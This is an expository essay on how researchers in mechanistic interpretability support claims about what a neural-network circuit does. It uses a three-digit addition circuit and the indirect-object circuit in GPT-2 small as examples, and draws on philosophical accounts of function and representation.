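# How a Circuit's Function Is Established in Mechanistic Interpretability, and What It Implies About Behaviour

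## Circuits, interventions and the kinds of claim made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the computation, which training produces. Researchers have to work it out afterwards from the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it produces as it runs). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test the hypothesis.

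Researchers usually describe their findings in terms of function, saying that a group of components "does addition" or that a layer "looks up facts". The evidence for such claims varies widely in strength. A researcher who says that components do addition may have shown only that the sum can be predicted from the network's activations, or may have traced the whole procedure and checked it by intervening on each step.

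### A running sum and the parts that add to it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. For each token position it keeps one long vector. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and each layer of the model adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer ℓ as

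h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of [Attn(k) + MLP(k)]

Here h(0) is the starting vector. Layer k has two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contribute the vectors Attn(k) and MLP(k). The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector along the way.

An attention module has several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over the positions in the text so far, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the MLP's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. In the prompt "327+471=", the model produces the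 first digit of its answer from the vector at the equals sign, so attention heads have to bring information about both numbers to that position before anything there can combine them.

In the computation graph, the nodes are the model's components, and an edge runs from component A to component B wherever A's output forms part of B's input. Because every component adds to the same residual stream, almost every component has an edge to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph whose components and edges, according to a researcher's hypothesis, together carry out a task.

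A circuit's nodes need not be attention heads or neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things like these are called "polysemantic", and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. Many researchers therefore prefer to use features as nodes, and usually take these to be directions in activation space, or weighted combinations of neurons. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions such that adding a few of them together approximately rebuilds any given activation.

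### From curve detectors to attribution graphs

*Zoom In* gave the idea of circuits its present form. It made three claims, which it called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Its best case was a family of curve-detecting neurons, for which Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments. Images optimised to make these neurons fire were full of curves. Rotating a curve made one neuron stop firing and its neighbour start. The weights leading into the neurons implemented a recognisable method of detecting curves, and when the researchers set weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Even so, the researchers did not rule out a rare second stimulus that also makes the neurons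 fire.

Work on language models has relied more on intervention. Barez and colleagues trace this work from 2021, when Elhage and colleagues described a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences in a tiny transformer, to 2023, when Wang and colleagues published a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Finding these circuits took a lot of manual labour. An algorithm called ACDC then automated the search. It starts at the output, replaces the activation sent along one edge at a time, and drops the edge if the effect falls below a threshold. ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward, because it uses gradients to approximate all the effects at once.

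*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) ends the same lineage with cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a model's MLPs. Researchers use them to draw an "attribution graph" of the features active on a single prompt, typically by tracing back from one output logit (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026). The replacements only approximate the MLPs, so the graph can omit part of the original computation.

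The word "circuit" now refers to either a set of components that accounts for performance over a whole dataset of prompts or a graph of what happened on a single prompt. An "addition circuit" of the second kind, found on 327+471, does not establish whether the same components play the same role on 888+99.

### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

Four techniques supply most of the evidence.

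In probing, researchers train a small extra model, the probe, to predict some quantity from the network's activations. For example, a probe might predict the first digit of a sum from the vector at the equals sign. This tests whether information about the quantity can be recovered at that place.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model's output depends on a component. They replace the component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. For example, they might set one attention head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes "327+471=" with 798.

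Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, they might take a head's output on "127+471=", where the answer is 598, insert it into the run on "327+471=", where the answer is 798, and check whether the logit for a first digit of 5 rises relative to the logit for 7. Barez and colleagues define the effect as M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is a measure of performance such as the difference between those two logits. Patching tests whether the difference between the two inputs affects the output through the patched component.

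Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. For example, a researcher might add the direction that separates subtraction prompts from addition prompts and see whether the model subtracts. This tests whether the direction can be used to control the model's behaviour.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort this evidence using Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Probes give evidence of associations, the lowest level. Ablation, patching and steering give evidence of the effects of interventions, the second level. The highest level concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened on this very input had some activation been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. If a researcher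 edits an activation and refusals become more frequent, the result supports the claim that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not support the claim that the edited site is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

### Six claims about a sum

Suppose a model outputs 798 after "327+471=" and does well on similar prompts. A researcher might claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

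1. The information is present: a probe can recover the sum from some component's activations.
2. The component affects the output: ablating or patching it changes the model's answers to addition prompts.
3. The component has a stated role: it works out, say, whether the tens column produces a carry.
4. A subgraph runs a stated algorithm on a stated domain: for all pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000, these components perform column addition with carries.
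5. The model's behaviour on that domain is due to this subgraph, and not to something else in the network.
6. The model meets a specification: for every such pair, it outputs the correct sum.

None of these claims entails the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) borrows three distinctions from neuroscience that explain the gaps between the earlier claims: between information a system represents and information it uses, between causal relevance and causal role, and between the roles of components and their organisation.

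**Represented and used.** In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign. They balanced their 800 prompts so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the late layers, probes recovered the first digit of the *correct* sum with over 90% accuracy. A probe that read only the model's own answer would have scored about half that. So the probes could recover the correct digit on many prompts where the model went on to output a wrong one.

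Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe was computing the sum itself from the two operands. The operands were already recoverable at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100% depending on the digit, but the correct sum became recoverable only much deeper in the network. They cautiously interpret the probes as cleaning up partial and noisy information about the result. The kind of probe also mattered. A probe that read the digit as a position along a straight line did poorly at every layer, while one that read it as an angle on a circle did well, so whether information counts as "present" always depends on the method used to extract it.

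When the model's answer is wrong, later components may still use the correct digit, but other contributions to the logits may outweigh it. Only an intervention can show whether the digit is used. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, intervened in a related case. In prompts of the form (a ± b) × c and (a ± b) + c, a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B separated plus from minus very reliably. Adding that direction while the model generated its answer did not make it answer as if the sign had changed.

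**Relevance and role.** Hu and colleagues use experiments on zebra finches to discuss the step from showing that a component matters to saying what it does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports the original experiments. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory input to another, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the bird's learned song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song had collapsed into something like a juvenile's babbling. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds resumed singing two days later with their old songs intact, without having practised in between. By the ordinary logic of ablation, the first result implies that Nif helps to produce the song, but the second shows that the birds can produce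 it without Nif.

Recordings from HVC explained the discrepancy. HVC's activity dropped sharply right after a lesion in Nif, then recovered along with the song. The sudden loss of input had temporarily knocked out HVC's own function. Nif was causally relevant to the song, since lesioning it disrupted singing, but the learned song did not depend on it.

The same inferential problem arises in transformers, although the parallel is loose because a transformer with fixed weights cannot recover over two days. Setting a head to zero can give later components an input unlike anything they received in training, so the damage may reflect their reaction to that input rather than the head's function. Conversely, the measured effect can understate the head's contribution because later components sometimes compensate for an ablated head within the same run, which researchers call self-repair.

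Quirke describes a case close to the running example. In Qwen, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. To test whether this head signals addition to the rest of the model, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt with the *same* computation as the target. The transplant therefore carried over general context and nothing specific to addition. That is perhaps unsurprising for a head in the first layer, where the stream holds only the starting vectors. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations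 of model and task, and does not claim that a portable "add" signal is absent everywhere else.

An edit can produce exactly the effect a role claim predicts even when the claim is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with an activation made up of two numbers, u and v. Suppose u is 1 when the sum needs a carry and 0 otherwise, but nothing downstream depends on u. The output depends strongly on v, which is 0 on all normal inputs. The activation is therefore (1, 0) on a prompt with a carry and (0, 0) on a prompt without one. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from the first run into the second, changes the second activation to (0.5, 0.5). Because v is no longer 0, the output changes as if the sum needed a carry. A researcher would report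 having found the carry signal, but the patch works through a route that the model never uses by itself.

Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the reverse also happens. When two pathways do the same work, ablating either one alone may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Claims about a circuit's function also raise an older question that philosophers of biology still dispute: what makes one of a part's many effects its function.

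Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components are connected. Even if one component computes the tens column and another the hundreds, the second might get the carry from the first or work it out separately from the operands. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from the mouse motor cortex, where activity in both hemispheres predicts the animal's next movement. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity returned to course after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, it did not return before the delay period was over. Both results were needed to show that each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it to the other. In a transformer, the corresponding test is to disturb the tens component and measure the carry downstream, along the hypothesised edge.

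People are also prone to guess the wrong algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues point to a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might have expected carrying. The prompt 327+471 would be a poor test of whether a model carries, because no column produces a carry. A procedure that adds each column and discards the carries still gets the right answer, 798. On 327+475, the same procedure gives 792 instead of 802. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a network implements a simpler model, turns such comparisons into a systematic test.

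**From an algorithm to the behaviour.** A subgraph can perform column addition correctly while the rest of the network gets the same sums another way, for instance from memorised pairs. The circuit then does implement the algorithm, but the algorithm accounts for the model's answers only in part or not at all. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, a property they call faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. That figure is rough, but it leaves considerable room for other causes.

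**From the behaviour to the specification.** If the subgraph that drops carries is wholly responsible for the model's answers, the claims up to this point can all hold, with "column addition without carries" as the stated algorithm, even though the model gets 327+475 wrong. An explanation of how a model produces its outputs can be given for wrong outputs as well as right ones. It supports a claim of correctness only when combined with a separate argument that the algorithm is correct for every input the specification covers.

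Checking the model against the specification doesn't require any of the claims about circuits either. There are 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000, and a tester could run the model on every one. Evidence about mechanism starts to matter for correctness when the domain is too large for that, as with sums of any length, sums phrased in words, or a requirement such as refusing harmful requests, where nobody can list the inputs.

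## What it means to say that a part of a network has a function

Suppose a circuit adds three-digit numbers but handles carries imperfectly. It carries into a column only when the two digits in the column to its right sum to ten or more, without counting any carry into that right-hand column. It correctly gives 792 for 327+465, because 7+5 produces a carry and 2+6+1 makes 9. For 327+475, it gives 702 instead of 802. The units produce a carry, so the tens column totals 2+7+1=10, but the circuit doesn't carry into the hundreds because 2+7 is only 9. The circuit makes this error whenever the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits sum to ten or more. That covers 12,600 of the 320,400 pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000, or about 4%, and the answer in these cases is always 100 too low.

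Whether this circuit "does addition" depends on what a function is, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Mapping, contribution, selected effect, purpose

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The flawed circuit computes a mapping, call it f, that differs from addition at 12,600 points. In this sense 702 is not a mistake, because f(327, 475) is 702, and any deterministic system computes its own mapping perfectly. The mapping does not specify how the system gets from input to output, so a claim about the mapping only has to get the outputs right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

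When biologists say that the heart's function is to pump, they usually mean that pumping helps explain what the circulatory system can do. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that scientists cite a part's function to give this kind of explanation. On his definition, the function of part x in system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by appealing to x's ability to φ. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes.

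Cummins's account fits a lot of interpretability research. It allows one attention head to have different functions relative to different capacities of the same model. It also allows a part to have a function without being necessary. Cummins's left kidney, for example, removes waste from his blood, even though he could do without it because his right kidney is healthy. But some analyses are barely worth giving. Cummins thinks an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the system's, the more they differ from the system's in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. "The model can add because it contains an addition circuit" meets none of these criteria well. An analysis into components that add single digits, components that detect sums of ten or more, and connections that combine the results meets them much better.

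Cummins insists that a part whose function is to pump must be capable of pumping. The flawed circuit can't add 327 and 475, so an analysis in his style would assign it a narrower function, such as adding numbers when no carry has to pass through a column whose digits sum to 9. Philosophers dispute whether this approach leaves any room for malfunction, but on a plain reading the circuit's answer of 702 doesn't count as a malfunction.

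Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, wanted a different notion of function mainly because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a defective can opener may never open a can, yet pumping and opening cans remain their functions. She defines a thing's function by its history. Very roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did. She grants that clouds function *as* rain-makers in the water cycle, but denies that making rain is what they are for. Accounts like hers, including the one in Larry Wright's 1973 paper "Functions", are usually called etiological. According to the handbook chapter *Function and Teleology*, they share the idea that a thing's function explains why it is there, as the ability to clear water explains why cars have windscreen wipers.

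In a neural network, training is the obvious candidate for the selector. Some theories of representation require representations to come out of a selective process like evolution, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that training meets this requirement. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the training data. If the flawed circuit persists because its sums lowered the loss, one can say that its function is to add and that 702 is a malfunction.

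Cummins rejected this kind of reasoning for organisms. He argued that mutations alter an organism's genetic plan without regard to what the resulting structure does. Natural selection can then remove a plan but cannot change it, so pumping blood doesn't explain why an animal has a heart. Even if this is right about organisms, it transfers badly to neural networks. Gradient descent calculates each update from the effect that the current weights have on the loss, so what a circuit did on earlier examples is among the causes of its present weights. Millikan's definition is still awkward to apply, because training modifies one network instead of making copies. One has to count the weights after each update as a slightly altered copy of the weights before it.

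Causal history may matter even to someone who shares Cummins's aims. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts that functional analysis explains what a system can do, not why its parts are present, but objects that Cummins goes too far in ruling out causal history altogether. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use a notion of normal function to explain how bodies operate, and that this notion can serve in those explanations even if selection determines normal functions.

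On the historical account, if molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a person, the double's heart would not have the function of circulating blood. Millikan accepts this, comparing the double's heart to fool's gold and noting that nothing so complex has ever arisen without the right kind of history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls a similar result, that such a creature's states would have no content, "arguably bad". In interpretability, a function that depends on history cannot be established by experiments on the finished network alone. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to every ablation and every patch, whatever their origins, so showing what training selected a circuit for also takes evidence about the training.

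Finally, people often use "function" to mean the purpose a designer had in mind. Cummins sets this meaning aside, because a device can be intended to prevent accidents without being able to prevent any. If developers trained a small network only to add, 702 goes against their purpose. But that purpose applies to the whole network, since they did not design the circuit and may not know it exists. The developers of a general language model may have had no intentions about three-digit sums. Cummins lists complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to differ.

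So two researchers can agree on every fact about the circuit and still disagree about whether it adds, if by "function" one means the mapping and the other means what training selected. They can resolve this disagreement by saying which they mean. People who settle on the mapping still face a harder problem.

### Plus and quus

Researchers usually have to infer a circuit's mapping from a sample of inputs. If someone tests the flawed circuit on 50 random pairs, there is about a 13% chance that none of them has a chained carry. Every observation would then fit both f and addition.

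Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains a famous extreme version of this, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then proposes that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*:

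x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks what fact about the person's past use of "plus" makes 125 the correct continuation and 5 a mistake.

Saying that a circuit has a function raises two separate questions. The first is what the circuit will output on an input nobody has tried. The second is what makes one output correct and another an error. Barman and colleagues stress that Kripke's argument is distinct from general doubts about induction, so answering the first question may not solve his problem.

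Researchers can predict a network's outputs much better than the sceptic says we can predict a person's answers. The weights determine the output for every input the model accepts, so anyone who wonders about 68+57 can run it. When there are too many sums to run, inspecting the mechanism can replace many of the tests. Each column of an addition involves two digits and possibly an incoming carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If a researcher checks all 200 and shows that the model applies the same operation in every column and passes the carries along, the result covers sums of any length, which no sample of outputs could do.

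But this depends on the network performing "the same operation in every column". A transformer may use different components for the hundreds than for the tens, and what they do in the first three columns doesn't determine what happens in the twentieth. "Column addition" and "column addition for the first twelve columns, then something else" can both fit everything the researcher has observed about the mechanism. The description of the mechanism therefore has the same problem as the description of the outputs, although the problem is smaller and a proof from the weights could sometimes remove it. Without such a proof, the researcher is again extending a general term, such as "carries" or "adds the digits", from the cases examined to other cases.

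Barman and colleagues measured exact-match accuracy on addition for models whose training included operands up to a certain number of digits. Accuracy was near-perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature extended the range, some considerably, but did not eliminate the collapse. Barman and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the rule, because a system that had learned it would keep working on longer numbers, or at worst degrade gradually as memory and precision ran out.

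I don't think the cliff settles that, though it counts in their favour.

 

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the distinction between competence and performance to point out that good scores may not reflect real competence, and that some errors don't conclusively show that competence is missing. For example, a network might run a general procedure for carrying in addition but fail because it cannot locate the thirteenth digit. Barman and colleagues themselves cite work in which success on longer sums depends heavily on how a model represents positions. Whether we describe such a network as doing addition with a faulty digit-finder or as computing a different function depends on where we draw the circuit's boundary.

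One reply to the sceptic is that a circuit's function is given by its dispositions, meaning what it would output on any input. Fixed weights make these dispositions unusually definite, but they are also finite. A model accepts only so much text, so no circuit is disposed to add arbitrarily long numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. The flawed circuit is disposed to output 702 for 327+475, so if its dispositions define its function, 702 is correct and the circuit cannot err. One could instead define the function by what the circuit would do under ideal conditions. But without already assuming what the circuit is for, it is hard to say which changes remove an interference and which turn it into a different circuit. Barman and colleagues also object that the appeal to dispositions leads to a regress, because the sceptic can ask what shows that the disposition is to add and not to "quadd".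 Running the model answers this only for the inputs tested.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which has an arbitrary exception built in, but simplicity depends on the vocabulary. In a language where "quus" is a basic term, addition is the function that needs an exception clause. For networks, the more relevant measure is how easily training can build the circuit, and the function with the shorter definition may not be the easier one to build. To compute f, each column needs information only from itself and its neighbours to the right, whereas in true addition a carry can travel the whole length of the number, as in 999,999 + 1. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, f could well be the simpler function.

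Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues present it, is that a continuation is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They object that this works less well for a model, which at test time faces only a benchmark, a record of past judgments about a fixed set of cases. They also note that the practice determines which answer is correct but doesn't show what capacity produces the answers. That seems right, and it is useful to keep these two questions separate when studying circuits. The people who ask for a sum supply the standard by which 802 is correct, so nothing inside the network has to supply it.

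### Harding's conditions and the possibility of error

Many claims about function are also claims about representation, such as the claim that a component "represents whether there is a carry". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle (the neuron or direction in activation space) from the content (what the vehicle represents), and criticises researchers for using "feature" for both.

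In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a vehicle R represents a property P in a given task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises them as follows.

1. Information: R bears information about P.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

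One component of the flawed circuit sends a carry to the hundreds column. Its activation contains information about whether the correct sum has a carry there, since the two agree on all but 12,600 pairs. A researcher can test whether the rest of the circuit uses this information by intervening to switch the component on. If the hundreds digit of the answer then goes up by one, the rest of the circuit uses the signal.

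The condition on misrepresentation is more contentious. The component stays off for 327+475, although the correct sum has a carry into the hundreds. It misrepresents this sum if its content is "the hundreds column receives a carry", but it is accurate here and on every other pair if its content is "the tens digits sum to ten or more". Both contents satisfy the conditions of information and use.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, that misrepresentation must be possible. Harding wanted representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion for representation. It also objects to making the criteria relative to a task, because that makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory.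 Dropping the condition still leaves the choice between the two contents, because anyone who says that the circuit "got the carry wrong" has already chosen one.

### A network that nearly runs an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues turn this into a general puzzle. In their example, a system sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm, M, checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A network might follow M except that one particular mismatched pair puts it into the state it normally enters for a match, so it gives the wrong answer. The natural explanation is that the network misrepresented the pair as matching.

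But another algorithm, M*, is identical to M except that its matching step includes this one exception. The network runs M* exactly but M only approximately, so on a strict definition of implementation it implements M* and not M, and the exception is not an error. To call the exception a mistake, we need a reason to prefer M even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest a few such reasons.

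Simplicity is one of them. M is shorter than M*, and ascribing simpler algorithms as a general practice may lead to better predictions. This is plausible when the exceptions are scattered. If an addition circuit failed on seventeen unrelated sums, "it adds, with occasional errors" would be a better description than addition plus a list of seventeen cases, and would predict new sums about as well. But the flawed circuit's 12,600 exceptions all come from one feature of its mechanism, and M* ("column addition with carries from the neighbouring digits only") is about as short as M ("column addition"). M* also correctly predicts 702 on 327+475, so simplicity and predictive success favour it here.

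A second reason comes from the larger system that contains the network. If that system treats certain outputs as errors and tends to correct them, M could serve as the standard towards which the network's outputs are corrected. For example, a language model that writes out its reasoning might produce 702, check it column by column, and change it to 802. This would be evidence that 702 counts as an error for the model as a whole, and researchers can look for it. Oddly, though, this would mean that the same circuit can make errors in a model that checks its work but not in one that doesn't. The checking procedure may also have exceptions, in which case the question of M or M* arises again for the checker.

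Training history offers a standard that doesn't depend on later checking. If developers trained the model on correct sums, then each time it answered 702 to 327+475, the loss was higher than it would have been for 802, and the update pushed the model towards 802. Training was therefore pushing towards M. But the training set contained finitely many sums, so it also fits quus-like functions. It also matters what training selected. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. If no earlier version of the flawed circuit handled a chained carry, success on chained carries cannot be part of why the circuit exists. Arguably, training selected it for adding in the other 96% of cases and for nothing in particular in the remaining 4%. Ordinary language models also train on text, in which some sums are wrong, and if a wrong sum is common enough, reproducing it lowers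 the loss.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, would help to decide between M and M*. If accuracy on chained carries was still rising when training stopped, it makes sense to call the circuit an unfinished version of M. If that accuracy had stayed at zero long after everything else settled, M* looks like the solution that training arrived at. Researchers rarely have this evidence. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes most circuit studies for examining a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

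None of these reasons makes M the right choice in every case. Geiger and colleagues themselves tie the choice to the purpose of the explanation, which is usually to predict behaviour on new inputs or after further training. In their example, a child succeeds at the matching task with shapes and faces but fails when arrows replace the faces. The child's internal state therefore represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. The same reasoning applies to a carry component that works for three digits and fails at the fourth. "Error" is the right word when someone can say where the standard comes from. Otherwise, it is safer to report a different function or a narrower domain.

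### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers often name a component after the function they attribute to it. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, called some of its attention heads "name movers" because they copy a name from earlier in the prompt to the output. The label is a convenient summary of what the heads do on those prompts, but read literally, it also implies that they handle names in particular, and that they do so on other prompts. Researchers can test both claims. To test the first, they could replace the name with "table" or "Paris" and see whether the heads copy that too. If the heads copy any word, "name" reflects the choice of prompts more than what the heads do. The label can also suggest that training produced the heads because they move names, which would take evidence from training to support.

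*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* describes a functional interpretation that later evidence did not support. It concerned neurons in image classifiers that fire for only one output class. Later work showed that these neurons are a side effect left over from early training and offer no workable way to interpret models that perform well, although they had once seemed promising for that purpose. The paper contrasts them with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and whose link to behaviour researchers confirmed throughout training and across different settings.

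Labels borrowed from cognitive science bring additional claims with them. "Global workspace", which Gurnee and colleagues used in July 2026, comes from a theory of the human mind that its proponents offer as a theory of consciousness. In that theory, a store of limited capacity broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes. Someone who applies the phrase to a network is claiming that many components read from the same place, that the place holds only a little at a time, and that information has to pass through it to become widely available. Separate experiments can test each of these claims, and a positive result on one is not evidence for the others, let alone for consciousness.

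"Addition circuit" is a label of the same kind. It predicts that the flawed circuit will answer 802 for 327+475. The clumsier label "adds three-digit numbers, with carries from the neighbouring digits only" correctly predicts 702.

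## Testing whether a circuit carries a behaviour

Researchers use two tests to show that a circuit carries a behaviour. In the faithfulness test, they let only the circuit run normally and check whether the behaviour remains. In the other test, they ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. Neither test shows which algorithm the circuit runs, and both are harder to interpret than they look. Many of the difficulties appeared in the study from which the field took its standard tests.

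### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the right name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 prompts, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

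A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find heads that might carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, replaces a head's output with the output it produces on another prompt, but only along chosen routes to later components. This separates the head's direct effect on the logits from effects that pass through other heads. The replacement prompts had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

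The circuit has 26 heads, and three classes of them perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and write the position of the earlier one into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, here John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name movers attend less to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together detect the repetition in a second way. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over if the regular ones are missing.

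Wang and colleagues ran separate tests on several of these classes. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads receive John's name or its position. Patching in outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with an altered position caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position caused less than 8% of that drop.

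To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over prompts that used the same template and three unrelated names. The logit difference fell to 3.10, 87% of the full model's. However, they left all the MLPs running. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of these together left the model unable to do the task. The task therefore depends on something the MLPs do that the circuit doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

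The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model tells the names apart by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

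### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many later studies report scores relative to a baseline. Let m(X) be the average of some measure, such as the logit difference, when only the components in X run normally and the researchers ablate the rest. M is the full model, C is the circuit, M∖C is everything outside the circuit, and ∅ is the case where they ablate everything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give these definitions:

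Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose a model's average logit difference on addition prompts is 4.0, and it is 0.5 when the researchers ablate everything. The circuit alone gets 3.3 and the rest of the model alone gets 1.2. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the researchers didn't subtract the 0.5 baseline, the circuit would seem to keep 3.3 / 4.0 = 82.5% of the behaviour, because the calculation would include the 0.5 that remains without any circuit.

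The two scores need not add up to 1. If a model contains two separate subgraphs that each produce the answer, each has a faithfulness of 1. Each also has a completeness of 1, because the model still produces the answer when that subgraph is removed.

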